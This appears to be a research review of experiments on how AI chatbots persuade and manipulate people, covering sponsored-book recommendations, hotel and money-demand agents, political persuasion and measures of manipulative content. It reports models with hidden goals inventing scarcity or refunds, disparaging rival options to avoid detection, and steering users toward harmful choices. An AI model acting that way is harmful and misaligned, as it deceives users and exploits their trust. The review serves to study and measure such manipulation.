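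Most of the promotional techniques resemble older categories, but the boundaries differ. In this study, an invented claim of popularity counts as embellishment or fabrication, but under Cialdini's definition it would be social proof, just as a true claim would. A count of social proof from this study therefore can't be compared with one based on his definition.

Coders labelled each description separately. Salvi and colleagues then calculated the differential deployment of each technique, which is how much more often it appeared in descriptions of sponsored books than in descriptions of the other books in the same conversation. Suppose a reader asks for a slow-burning thriller and the chatbot offers three books, of which only A is sponsored:

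| Description | Cialdini's principles | Salvi and colleagues' techniques |
|---|---|---|
| A: "You asked for a slow burn, and this is a masterpiece. Over 50,000 readers rate it 4.2." | social proof, perhaps consistency | positive amplification, personalisation, social proof |
| B: "A detective investigates a disappearance in Norway." | none | understated description |
| C: "Well plotted, though it may be too dark for some." | none | active hedging |

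Of the three descriptions, only the sponsored one uses social proof, a difference of +100 percentage points. Active hedging appears in one of the two other descriptions but not in the sponsored one, a difference of −50 percentage points.

A coder who applied Cialdini's list to each description separately would find no technique in those of B or C. B's description is accurate and reads like a catalogue entry, and C's may be a fair warning. They help sell A only because the chatbot describes A differently. To detect this, researchers need labels for flat and hedged descriptions, and they need to compare how those labels apply across the books. If the chatbot had described all three books as flatly as B, "understated description" would apply to every book and its differential would be zero.

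### Which techniques went with a choice

The second column gives the average differential when the chatbot openly tried to persuade. The third uses a statistical model of all three persuasion conditions to estimate how much more likely a reader was to choose a sponsored book if the chatbot applied the technique only to sponsored books (or, for hedging and flat description, only to their rivals) rather than equally to all books.

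| Technique | Differential (points) | Change in chance of choosing a sponsored book (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive amplification | +96 | −8.0 | −22.4 to 6.5 |
| Personalisation | +65 | +11.8 | 3.8 to 19.8 |
| Embellishment | +43 | +4.3 | −3.6 to 12.1 |
| Social proof | +33 | −2.6 | −10.9 to 5.7 |
| Hard fabrication | +3 | −16.3 | −42.3 to 9.7 |
| Active hedging | −55 | +20.9 | 10.9 to 31.0 |
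| Understated description | −42 | +18.9 | 7.7 to 30.0 |

Hedging about rivals and describing them flatly were the strongest predictors of the reader's choice, followed by personalisation. None of the other eight techniques, including social proof from Cialdini's list, was significantly associated with that choice.

Salvi and colleagues conclude that the models persuade more by diminishing the alternatives than by praising the sponsored book. That may be right, but the intervals for hedging, flat description and personalisation overlap a good deal, and praise varied too little for the data to show its effect.

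These associations do not show that the techniques caused readers' choices, as Salvi and colleagues acknowledge, because the models chose their techniques in response to each conversation. For example, if a reader wants a cookbook for beginners and only the sponsored book is suitable, the model has an honest reason to warn that the others may be too advanced, but the reader would probably have chosen the sponsored book anyway. Conversations like this would link hedging to choices even if hedging had no effect. To rule this out, researchers would have to decide at random which chatbots are allowed to hedge.

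The labels may also be biased, because the three LLMs that applied them to the full set of conversations were told which books were sponsored, though they were instructed to ignore this. If the information made them more likely to see praise in descriptions of sponsored books and flatness in the others, the differentials are too large. But word counts, which don't depend on judgement, show the same asymmetry. Under open persuasion, descriptions of sponsored books were on average 67 words longer than the others.

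### The effect of asking for subtlety

When the models were prompted to avoid detection, the differential for personalisation fell from +65 to +33 points. The differential also shrank for hedging about rivals, from −55 to −38, and for flat description, from −42 to −8. This is the clearest evidence that the prompt affects which techniques a model uses, because the task, the models and the labels stayed the same.

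Some of the change came from following instructions. The prompt for subtle persuasion also told the models to keep all descriptions similar in length, so the near disappearance of flat descriptions does not show that the models inferred on their own that these look suspicious. Even with this instruction, descriptions of sponsored books were 29 words longer.

Readers chose sponsored books 20.5 percentage points less often under subtle persuasion than under open persuasion. In the statistical model, changes in the eleven techniques account for 11.8 of those points. When Salvi and colleagues added measures of length and style, only 1.7 points remained unexplained. Together, the techniques and these added measures seem to capture most of what differed between the two kinds of conversation, although the cookbook problem applies here too.

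The experiment cannot show how the same models would describe books if they were only trying to help. The prompt for the chatbot without a persuasive aim told it not to write descriptions, and the screen showed those from the catalogue instead. Salvi and colleagues report that this chatbot described sponsored and other books in much the same way. But the software chose the sponsored books at random, so their catalogue descriptions would have matched the others on average, however the models themselves would have described them.

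### Donations, hotels and demands for money

Other studies have applied existing lists to AI-written persuasion. Fan and colleagues, for example, applied Zeng and colleagues' taxonomy to the sentences of their three AI agents. The paper names the model behind the agents as GPT-4o in one place and GPT-4.1 in another. The table gives the share of each agent's sentences with some of the labels:

| Label | Charity donation | Money for no stated cause | Hotel booking |
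|---|---|---|---|
| Information-based | 10.2% | 2.4% | 6.7% |
| Credibility-based | 8.9% | 2.3% | 5.6% |
| Relationship-based | 7.8% | 8.9% | 4.0% |
| Emotion-based | 7.1% | 5.0% | 7.6% |
| Information bias | 2.7% | 9.4% | 23.2% |
| Scarcity-based | 0.0% | 6.4% | 15.0% |
| Norm-based | 0.9% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Deception | 0.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| No persuasion strategy | 52.1% | 47.9% | 31.3% |

Scarcity varies most strikingly. It accounts for 15% of sentences in the hotel task, or 22% if we leave out greetings and other sentences with no strategy.

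But Fan and colleagues gave the promoted hotels fewer free rooms to encourage scarcity appeals. In the excerpt of the hotel list they published, promoted hotels have one to three rooms left and the others have nine to twelve. The prompt also told the agent that it could "leverage availability". The 15% therefore shows that the agent used a selling point it was given, and isn't evidence that LLMs generally favor scarcity appeals.

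The agent that asked for money had instructions to manipulate the other person into paying as soon as possible. Of its 3,610 sentences, 230 received the scarcity label, although it had no stock that could run out. The conversation was limited to ten rounds, so the agent had one real deadline to mention. It probably invented any other shortage or deadline.

The deception count is harder to believe. The LLM labelled only 35 of this agent's sentences as deceptive, although the agent's instructions were to do anything in its power to extract money. A labeller that sees only the text cannot check whether a promise is true. One participant who paid explained that the agent had said a refund was possible, but its instructions did not mention refunds.

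The hotel agent's task resembled the bookshop agent's. In each round, it presented one promoted hotel and four others, which under its prompt it could use for comparison but not promote directly. Labels for single sentences can't record that an agent said less about the other four hotels. The hotel counts may therefore leave out the kind of contrast that best predicted choices in the bookshop.

### Arguments between models

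In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, one LLM tries to change another LLM's position on claims taken mostly from online debates. Evidence, credibility and impact were the most common strategies under Chen and Yang's labels, for both small and large models.

This looks like the opposite of the bookshop result, where a measure of analytical language was lower for sponsored books than for the others. The difference may come mainly from the task, since evidence such as statistics is more useful in a debate about public policy than in choosing a novel. The studies also had different aims, as the debate study set out to examine how a model persuades without deception by choosing what information to reveal.

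The result also depends partly on the labels. Chen and Yang's list has a category for evidence but none for hedging about a rival. Its "credibility" category also includes social proof, so we can't tell from the result whether the models relied on experts or on majorities.

### Plans and finished messages

*Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* compares what a model planned with what it wrote. Persuader agents argued for or against policy statements in simulated social networks of 18 to 42 agents. At each step, the model wrote a plan, then chose an action, such as a post, a comment or a like, and wrote any text the action required. GPT-5 mini labelled the plans and the texts with Cialdini's original six principles.

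Only 72.7% of the principles in the plans also appeared in the texts. For example, an agent might plan to mention that other cities have already adopted a policy, then write a post that argues only that it would save money. The plan would be labelled social proof, but the post would have no label. Social proof and commitment had the largest losses, although they were still the most common principles in the GPT models' finished texts. The researchers found that likes, reposts and follows did not convey the missing principles either.

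Labelling errors probably explain part of the gap. Two people judged 87.3% of the classifier's decisions correct, but they checked only its labels for finished texts, not for plans. If every planned principle reached the text, and the classifier labelled all the plans correctly but detected only 85% of the principles in the texts, the match would be 85%. Errors alone would then produce about half of the observed gap. Plans may also be easier to label, because a plan can name its principle outright.

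Even if the true gap is smaller, labeling plans is a poor substitute for labeling messages. Someone who monitored only the agents' plans would overestimate how much social proof the recipients saw.

A short list of principles also makes overlap between messages hard to interpret. In the second and third rounds, 94% of the recipients' messages shared at least one principle with an earlier message from a persuader. *Belief Cascades* treats this as echoing, but with only six labels and several allowed per message, much of the overlap could be coincidence.

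### What the counts depend on

LLMs favoured different techniques in different settings. They used superlatives and personalisation to sell books, biased presentation and scarcity to fill hotel rooms, and evidence in debates. In the social network, the GPT models relied most on commitment and social proof among the principles GPT-5 mini could record. Cialdini's list does not cover evidence, so evidence could have been the agents' main technique without appearing in the results.

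Each study applied its own list of labels to its own material, so it is hard to separate the effect of the labels from the effect of the task. Researchers could do so with little work by relabelling the same book descriptions with Cialdini's principles and with Chen and Yang's categories. If social proof looked common under one list but was counted as "credibility" under the other, the difference could only come from the labels.

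### What the classic lists leave out

Omission is the hardest gap to close, because a coder cannot mark words that aren't there. A flat description gives a reader less reason to want a book, but it contains no false claims or pressure. Coders can detect the omission only if they know what else the model could have included, for example from the catalogue, or if they can compare the description with the model's description of another book.

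Cialdini's list doesn't distinguish false claims from true ones. Clear falsehoods were rare in the bookshop, with a differential of +3 points, but coders could call a claim false only if it contradicted the catalogue. They labelled claims about critics and readers as embellishment when the catalogue couldn't settle them, and some of those claims were probably false. The figure for hard fabrication therefore probably understates how often the models misled people.

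Personalisation partly overlaps with consistency, since the chatbot reminds readers of what they said they wanted. But a good bookseller also connects a book to the customer's taste, and a reader who follows that advice may be choosing well. Personalisation is suspect in the bookshop because the chatbot explained much more often why the sponsored book suited the reader, although that book was chosen at random.

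The amount of text also matters. In the bookshop, each extra word about a sponsored book, relative to its rivals, went with a rise of about 0.3 points in the chance that the reader chose a sponsored book. A longer description may contain more reasons, or it may just hold the reader's attention. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion*, DeepSeek-R1 moved its listener, another LLM, by an average of 0.23 points on a seven-point scale with one message and by 1.27 points over three rounds. That is more than five times the effect for three times as many messages, so quantity alone may not explain it. Larger models also repeated themselves less from one message to the next. A coder who records only that all three messages used evidence would miss how much they repeated each other and how many separate claims the listener heard.

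## Experiments that give an AI a persuasion technique to use

The bookshop chatbots chose their own techniques. Researchers can test a technique's effect more directly by randomly assigning which one a model must use. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They had 19 LLMs hold text conversations with 76,977 adults in the UK, each about one of 707 political positions. People rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and a control group chatted about a neutral subject, such as cats or office work.

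### Eight prompts for changing political opinions

The researchers gave the model one of eight prompts in each conversation. The plain prompt only told it to be as persuasive as it could. The other seven each added what the researchers call a strategy, which combines several techniques. The effects in this table are averages over three experiments. The claim counts come from the third experiment, which used only large commercial models.

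| Prompt | What the model had to do | Effect compared with the plain prompt (points) | Checkable claims per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Lead with new facts and evidence | +2.29 | 21.8 |
| Mega | Use any of the other strategies, or none | +1.37 | 12.4 |
| Debate | Combine many arguments and rebut objections | +1.26 | 12.8 |
| Norms | Show that other people agree | +0.04 | 12.0 |
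| Storytelling | Tell stories of personal experience | −0.02 | 6.9 |
| Moral reframing | Connect the position to the person's own values | −0.78 | 2.1 |
| Deep canvassing | Draw out the person's views before arguing | −1.53 | 2.4 |
| Plain | Be persuasive | – | 4.3 |

Compared with the control group, the plain prompt moved opinions by 8.3 points and the information prompt by 10.6. The models therefore produced most of their effect without any advice on how to persuade.

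The norms prompt comes closest to social proof, and on average it was no more persuasive than the plain prompt. Social proof may still be useful to an AI, because a model with the plain prompt could also mention that most people agree. The comparison measures only the effect of telling the model to concentrate on doing so. The subject may also matter, since many of these participants had a political opinion to defend, unlike the guests in the hotel experiments.

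Moral reframing and deep canvassing did worse than the plain prompt. Deep canvassing comes from door-to-door campaigns, and its prompt had the model ask questions and reflect the answers back before offering any evidence. Conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes, so the listening may have left little time for persuading. Storytelling had a different handicap, because its prompt called for a story about someone the model had recently spoken to online, which an LLM would have to invent.

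### Claim density

Claim density is the number of fact-checkable claims a persuader makes in a conversation. Across the eight prompts, its correlation with persuasion was 0.76, although the 95% interval runs from 0.05 to 0.99. Each additional claim was associated with another 0.30 points of opinion change. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that AI persuades mainly by supplying large amounts of information.

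The norms prompt does not fit this pattern. In the third experiment, models with this prompt made 7.6 more claims per conversation than models with the plain prompt. At 0.30 points per claim, that should have added about 2.3 points, but Hackenburg and colleagues' supplement shows a loss of 0.9. The debate prompt produced almost the same number of claims as the norms prompt, yet people in those conversations ended up 2.1 points more favourable. The subject of the claims probably explains the difference. A claim that 60% of residents support a policy is as easy to fact-check as a claim about what the policy costs, but it is a weaker reason to think the policy will work.

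The researchers also trained a program to choose the most persuasive of at least 12 candidate replies at each turn. With the open models, this raised persuasion by 2.32 points but added only 1.15 claims per conversation, which would account for about 0.35 points at the same rate per claim. The program was probably selecting for something besides added facts. Coders could look for it by labelling the chosen and rejected replies with a detailed list of techniques.

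### Getting people to sign a petition

All of these results concern opinions, while Cialdini's principles are about compliance. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, measured whether people signed real petitions on issues such as electoral reform and the treatment of pigs. A signature counted only if the participant entered a name and email address on a separate website. In the second of two experiments, four models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, used eight strategies with about 1,000 people each. About 2,000 others discussed a neutral subject.

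| Strategy | What the model tried to do | Increase in signing (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| All combined | Choose freely among the other seven | 23.7 |
| Implementation intentions | Settle when, where and how the person would act | 21.2 |
| Commitment escalation | Lead the person from shared values to an explicit pledge | 20.6 |
| Emotional activation | Arouse empathy and outrage | between 16.2 and 20.6 |
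| Identity labelling | Describe the person as someone who acts on her values | between 16.2 and 20.6 |
| Anticipated regret | Have the person imagine regretting inaction | between 16.2 and 20.6 |
| Impact information | Show what one person's action achieves | between 16.2 and 20.6 |
| Issue information | Give new facts about the cause | 16.2 |

Hackenburg and colleagues show the results for emotional activation, identity labelling, anticipated regret and impact information only in a graph. The overall increase was 19.7 points, which implies that these four averaged about 19. With 1,000 people per strategy, chance could easily produce gaps of two or three points, so the order of the middle rows is weak evidence of which strategies work better. The difference between the top and bottom rows is too large to dismiss as chance.

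Commitment escalation is the only strategy here that clearly corresponds to one of Cialdini's principles, commitment and consistency. It resembles foot-in-the-door, except that the small steps are statements rather than favours. Identity labelling also relies on people wanting to act in line with their view of themselves. It differs from unity because the model attributes an identity to the person without claiming to share it.

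Part of the 20.6-point increase for commitment escalation may come from spending several minutes discussing the petition with a persuader who wants a signature, so the figure does not measure how well an appeal to consistency works. The control group here talked about something else, such as recycling, whereas the control group in the human foot-in-the-door experiments received a plain request. Adding a group in which the AI described the petition and asked people to sign would show how much the technique adds.

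Participants also rated how strongly they had experienced what each strategy was meant to produce, such as strong emotion or a definite plan. The strategies mostly worked as intended on this measure, with each scoring highest on the experience it targeted. The strategies therefore differed in the experiences people reported, but people signed at fairly similar rates. Several mechanisms may be about equally effective, or something else the conversations had in common may have caused most of the persuasion.

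### Whether a change of opinion predicted a signature

The eight strategies' effects on support for a petition were only weakly correlated with their effects on signing it (0.18). Issue information, for example, raised support more than any other strategy but was the least effective at getting people to sign. In the first experiment, the correlation across 15 combinations of model and prompt was 0.05.

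With only eight strategies, these correlations are imprecise, and a measured value of 0.18 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. They also compare strategies, not people, so individuals who changed their minds may still have been more likely to sign. Still, across the strategies, people's reports of how much they had learned were strongly correlated with opinion change (0.85) but not with signing (−0.16), which is better evidence that the two outcomes have different causes.

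Hackenburg and colleagues found a plausible reason for the difference. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the increase in signing came mainly from people who already did. Someone who already supports electoral reform, for example, doesn't need more information about it but may never have signed anything. Researchers who want to know whether a technique label predicts persuasion therefore have to decide which outcome they mean, because the label "information" would predict opinion change well but signing poorly.

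### AI against expert persuaders

In most of their third project, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues returned to studying opinions and used the information prompt throughout. They did not tell participants whether their partner was human. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They voted on the issues in advance and had about eight paid hours to research them.

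| Human persuaders | Opinion change they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. This narrowed the gap between the debaters and the AI but did not close it.

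Without a limit on its output, the AI produced 294 words in less than a second, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, it did as well as the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6). It also made about 12 claims per conversation instead of 37.

Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, claim density accounted for 89% of the variation in average persuasion (R² = 0.89). The relationship is logarithmic, so going from 5 claims to 10 is associated with the same gain as going from 20 to 40. However, the analysis compares group averages, and the groups differed in other ways. For example, the limit on the AI changed both the length of its messages and the wait between them. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that long, rapid messages may leave people less opportunity to think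 of objections, which would make the messages more persuasive even if the number of claims did not matter.

The coached debaters are also a partial exception. After coaching, they made about 1.6 more claims per conversation, a 54% increase, which implies a total of four to five. The slowed AI needed about 12 claims to achieve the same effect. The debaters either chose better claims or did something else that a count of claims does not capture.

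A final experiment measured donations to Save the Children. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. The AI was prompted to explain what individual donations achieve. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7 pence.

This shows that an AI with an impact prompt can raise money, but not that impact information was the reason, because the study did not test the AI with any other prompt. Participants rated the AI higher than the canvassers on all seven processes from the petition study. The largest difference was in making a concrete plan to act, which the prompt had not emphasised. The model may have used that technique anyway, or people who have just donated may rate everything about the conversation more highly.

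### Information as a rival to technique

The opinion experiments support the simple explanation that an AI persuades by giving people more reasons than a human can, and that psychological technique matters little. Results from the human persuaders provide some further support. They said they had relied mainly on stories, values or careful listening in 71% of their conversations, and these conversations persuaded no better than those based on facts.

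But a large number of claims could itself be a shortcut. In Petty and Cacioppo's terms, someone may weigh 37 claims one by one, or may conclude that a position with so many claims supporting it is probably right. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell from their data which of these happened. Some of their results seem to favour the shortcut. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and people's sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what they heard was false. However, someone who can't check a false claim may think about it just as carefully as a true one.

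The norms result is evidence against the simplest version of the shortcut explanation. If people merely registered how many claims they heard, 12 claims about who agrees should have worked about as well as 13 arguments about the policy. The follow-up surveys are weaker evidence against the explanation. Attitudes based on shortcuts should fade faster, but the AI kept at least as large a share of its effect as the human persuaders did. After a median of ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, and effects that small are hard to compare. A better test would hold the number of claims constant and vary their strength. If ten trivial facts moved people as far as ten good ones, the number of claims would be acting as a cue.

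The prompts are also poor tests of single principles, because most of them mix several. The information prompt included an instruction to cite expert opinions, which is an appeal to authority. The norms prompt combined requests for evidence of local support (social proof), endorsements from respected figures (authority) and an opening that established shared community membership (unity). The debate prompt listed 13 kinds of appeal, including authority and public opinion. When one prompt beats another, we can conclude that its set of instructions worked better, but not that information, for example, persuades better than authority.

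No arm tested reciprocity or scarcity. Scarcity hardly applies to an opinion about taxes, but it could apply to a petition that closes at midnight or a charity's matching offer that expires. The comparison between information and technique therefore covers only the techniques that political campaigners use. To extend it to Cialdini's principles, researchers could have an AI present the same eight facts about a pair of headphones to every customer and add "only two pairs left" for a random half. Any difference in sales would then come from the scarcity line.

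### A manipulator with and without a list of tactics

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing whether an AI benefits from knowing the psychologists' categories. The researchers gave 233 people imaginary problems, such as choosing a fitness tracker or dealing with criticism at work, each with one good solution and three harmful ones. GPT-4o gave the advice in one of three roles. The neutral agent tried to help. The manipulative agent had a hidden incentive to promote one of the harmful options. The third agent had the same incentive and a list of established manipulation tactics from the psychological literature.

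| Agent | Switched to a harmful option: purchases | Switched to a harmful option: emotional problems |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 12.8% |
| Manipulative | 61.4% | 42.3% |
| Manipulative, with a list of tactics | 59.6% | 41.5% |

The paper's abstract gives 35.8% and 62.3% for the first two purchase figures, which does not change the main finding that the hidden incentive made a large difference and the list made almost none.

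Even without the list, the manipulative agent had instructions to reason about the user's beliefs and personality and then select a strategy. GPT-4o's training data presumably included many discussions of flattery and false urgency, so it could use the same tactics without the list. The experiment therefore shows that naming the tactics in a prompt adds little. To learn whether the tactics themselves matter, the researchers would have to forbid one agent to use them and check that its replies didn't contain them.

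The study was also small, with about 39 people for each combination of agent and type of problem, so it could have missed a difference of ten percentage points. The list increased the agent's effect on people's ratings of the options for purchases but reduced it for emotional problems.

The agent with the list also rarely used urgency, the tactic closest to scarcity. It did so in only 3.0% of its replies about purchases and 0.3% of those about emotional problems, and used pleasant tactics such as charm more often. The list also made more people suspicious. In the purchase task, 28.9% mentioned signs of a hidden motive after talking to the agent with the list, compared with 13.2% for the other manipulative agent. Textbook tactics may be easier to recognise than whatever the model does on its own.

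### Principles that need a person

Some of Cialdini's principles, such as scarcity and consistency, depend little on who is speaking. If only two pairs of headphones remain, the shortage is equally real whether a person or a program reports it. A program can also truthfully remind a customer that they said sound quality matters most. Reciprocity, liking and unity depend more on the speaker because they describe a relationship with somebody, as does authority when it rests on the speaker's own standing.

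Reciprocity is the most doubtful of these, because a chatbot gives up nothing when it does a favour, whereas a stranger who gives someone a cola has paid for it. None of the experiments in this section had an AI do someone a favour before making a request. The 1996 experiment in which students kept their commitments to a computer tested consistency, not reciprocity.

People might also feel indebted to the machine's owner. Suppose a shop's chatbot gives a customer a free headphone case, and she is then asked to write a review by the same chatbot, a different chatbot at the same shop or another shop. If she feels indebted to the chatbot, she should be less willing whenever the chatbot changes, whereas if she feels indebted to the shop, only a change of shop should matter. This is the change-of-requester test from research on door-in-the-face. A text coder would label all three conversations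 as reciprocity.

The liking principle seems to apply better to AI, at least in that people enjoy talking to it. UBC Science's *Can AI persuade you to go vegan—or harm yourself?* (2025) describes an experiment in which people found GPT-4 more pleasant to talk to than human persuaders. GPT-4 agreed with them more often and used more pleasantries. But it also made more arguments and gave practical help, such as naming vegan brands, so its pleasantness may not be what persuaded them.

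In the debater study, participants rated the slowed AI 7.5 points more human-like than the unrestricted AI on a 100-point scale, but 6.4 points less enjoyable, and it persuaded them less. An AI evidently doesn't need to seem more human to be more likeable or more persuasive. The limit reduced the ratings for strong arguments and learning by about twice as much as the rating for enjoyment, so liking probably contributed less to persuasion than information did.

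A chatbot can appeal to authority by quoting an expert, such as a cardiologist, and this could work much as it does for a salesperson. It is harder to tell whether people treat the chatbot itself as an expert. UBC Science reports that GPT-4 used more long words, which "perhaps made it seem more authoritative". Sabour and colleagues suggest that people trust AI too much on purchases because they consider it objective, and participants did switch to harmful options more often with purchases than with emotional problems. But the harmful options also differed, and a hidden subscription fee may be harder to spot than bad advice about a friend.

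Few experiments have tested unity. A chatbot can't truthfully write "as a fellow veteran", although it can report that other veterans support a charity, which is closer to social proof. The norms prompt told models to begin by establishing a shared community with the user, and it was no more persuasive than the plain prompt. This only weakly suggests that the appeal is ineffective when it comes from a machine, because the prompt contained so much else.

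### Arguing less with a machine

People may also respond to a machine in ways that researchers studying human persuaders did not anticipate. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether morning or evening is the better time to exercise. An LLM wrote all the replies and argued against the opinion each participant first gave, but only some participants believed their partner was an AI. The others believed it was another participant.

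People argued back less when they thought they were talking to an AI, and they changed their minds more. Tomaino proposes that they saw no point in arguing, and people who give up on changing the other side's mind also stop rehearsing their own reasons. In pilot studies, participants rated AI as harder to persuade than a person, and many thought that it had no real opinions or that its position was fixed in advance.

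No principle on Cialdini's list describes this. The message need not contain a special technique, because the effect comes from recipients questioning it less. A technique could therefore have a larger effect from a machine than from a person for reasons unconnected with its usual mechanism. If a chatbot's scarcity warning led to more sales than a human's, customers might want the product no more than before but be less inclined to question the warning.

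The same belief could weaken other techniques. According to Cialdini, door-in-the-face depends on the listener seeing the smaller request as a concession. A customer who thinks a chatbot's position is programmed may see the second offer as part of a script, and so feel no obligation to make a concession in return.

Tomaino's summary omits the size of the difference, and other evidence conflicts with this finding. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, cite earlier work in which conversations persuaded people about equally whether they thought their partner was an AI or a human. That work concerned conspiracy beliefs, which people may defend more firmly than a preference for morning exercise, whoever they are talking to. Only an experiment that used both topics could confirm this.

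### Telling people what the chatbot is for

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's own experiment varied what people knew about the chatbot. In July 2026, 1,500 adults in the UK talked to a chatbot that used the information prompt from the 2025 study. All of them had heard that the chat came from a campaign promoting the policy. One group also saw a prominent "AI-generated" label. Another group saw the label and a card quoting the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for, its method and the order to conceal its goal.

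| What people saw | Opinion change (points) |
|---|---|
| No disclosure | 12.6 |
| AI label | 13.1 |
| AI label and the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 |

The label made no difference, probably because nearly everyone already knew they were talking to an AI. Between 98% and 99% of each group, including the one without a label, said so afterwards. The experiment therefore doesn't test Tomaino's claim, which requires some people to believe that they are talking to a person.

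Disclosing the instructions halved the effect. People who saw them mentally argued back more and considered the conversation more manipulative, as would be expected if they had recognised a persuasion attempt. They did not leave early, and they wrote slightly more messages than the control group. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr asked about counterarguing and manipulation only after measuring opinions, so they cannot establish that the extra counterarguing caused the smaller change in opinion.

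It is also unclear which part of the card mattered. Every group knew that the campaign had an interest in its own policy, so revealing the method or the order to conceal the goal may have had more effect than revealing the intent to persuade. In the bookshop experiment by Salvi and colleagues, a warning and "Sponsored" labels made no significant difference, possibly because they revealed a commercial interest but not the instructions. Researchers could test this by showing some people only the chatbot's position, others its position and method, and others the full card.

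The chatbot had no information about which group a person was in, so it had the same instructions and argued the same way with everyone. A coder labelling the conversations would have found much the same techniques in all three groups, and could not have predicted from the labels that one group would be only half as persuaded as the others.

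## Ways of measuring persuasive and manipulative content

Researchers who study persuasive messages can measure four main things: whether a message contains a persuasion technique, how often a model attempts persuasion, whether people change their minds or act, and whether a simulated recipient (an LLM playing the part of a person) does so.

### One hotel reply, true and false

Suppose a traveller asks a hotel's chatbot about Saturday night, and it replies, "We have two rooms left, so I'd book today." In one case the booking system shows two free rooms, and in the other it shows twenty.

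| Measure | Two rooms are free | Twenty rooms are free |
|---|---|---|
| Technique | scarcity | scarcity |
| Attempt to persuade | yes | yes |
| People's response | some travellers book today | about as many book today, if they can't check |
| Simulated recipient's response | books or doesn't | the same |

All four measures give the same result for the true claim and the false one, because the coder, the traveller and the simulated traveller see the same words in both cases. Researchers can detect the difference only by comparing the claim with the hotel's records or following the travellers long enough to learn whether they regretted booking.

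### Counting techniques and counting attempts

Counting techniques requires more of a taxonomy than other measures do. Coders must be able to apply each category's definition to a text, and the definition of a category meant to capture manipulation should also specify whether it matters if a claim is true. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) counted uses of eight techniques, which they call manipulative cues, in conversations with Google's Gemini 3 Pro. One is "false urgency or scarcity". Despite the name, its definition covers any pressure to decide that stresses limited time or creates a sense of scarcity, so both hotel replies could count.

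Their definition of false promises is stricter because it covers only promises of highly unlikely outcomes. A similar condition for scarcity would separate the two replies, but coders would need access to the booking system to apply it. The count is also a poor measure of severity. The main figure is the share of replies with at least one cue, so a mild appeal to guilt counts as much as an attempt to make someone doubt her own memory.

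*It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) measures attempts to persuade, whether or not they succeed. An attempt is content that appears intended to shape, reinforce or change someone's beliefs, attitudes or intended actions. In the test, one LLM tries to persuade another, which plays a sceptical user, and an evaluator model decides whether each message was an attempt. The 600 topics range from harmless facts to calls for violence. Kowal and colleagues ignore success because a message that fails with one listener may work on another, and because nobody could ethically test whether a model can talk real people into violence.

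This measure doesn't require a list of techniques, but it does require a clear boundary between persuading and informing, which people don't always agree on. The evaluator matched the majority view of three human annotators on 84% of messages (a kappa of 0.66), but on harmless factual topics the annotators barely agreed with each other (a kappa of 0.15). The evaluator did badly on finer scales. When the persuader was told to argue at one of 100 levels of intensity, the evaluator identified the level barely better than chance and chose values such as 85 too often.

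An honest argument for vaccination and the false hotel claim would both count as attempts, so a high rate is worrying only if the goal is harmful. The persuaders were also explicitly told to persuade, so the test measures what a model will do on request, not how often it would try unprompted. GPT-4o attempted persuasion on 59 of the 100 most harmful topics, although it refused every request for direct help with the same acts. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) later found that newer GPT and Claude models almost never complied on extreme topics, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request.

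### Measuring changes in people

Akbulut and colleagues also measured people's beliefs and behaviour. Their nine experiments had 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India, who considered a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. About a third read cards that favoured one side. The rest talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal. Its prompt also told it to use manipulative cues in half of these conversations, and not to deceive people or invent misinformation in the other half.

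The table shows how many people who began on the opposite side switched to the side the cards or the model favoured. The percentages come from the published counts.

| Subject | Cards | AI with a hidden goal | AI told to use manipulative cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Investment | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Supplement | 46% | 41% | 55% |

In the policy conversations, the model used at least one cue in 30.3% of its replies when told to manipulate and in 8.8% otherwise. Counting cues would therefore make the version told to manipulate look more than three times as manipulative, yet the two versions changed people's minds about equally often, with a three-point gap that could easily be chance.

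The instruction to manipulate made a clear difference for supplements. But Akbulut and colleagues counted cues only in the policy conversations, so it is unclear whether more frequent cues caused that difference.

Individual cues also predicted persuasion poorly. People who encountered appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to move towards the model's position, while those who encountered it maligning another group were more likely to. But the model may have turned to fear after people resisted, as with guilt in the charity conversations.

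Researchers can measure a conversation's total effect without a taxonomy of persuasion techniques. They need one only if they want to find out which part of the conversation caused the effect, and in that case they must also assign the techniques at random.

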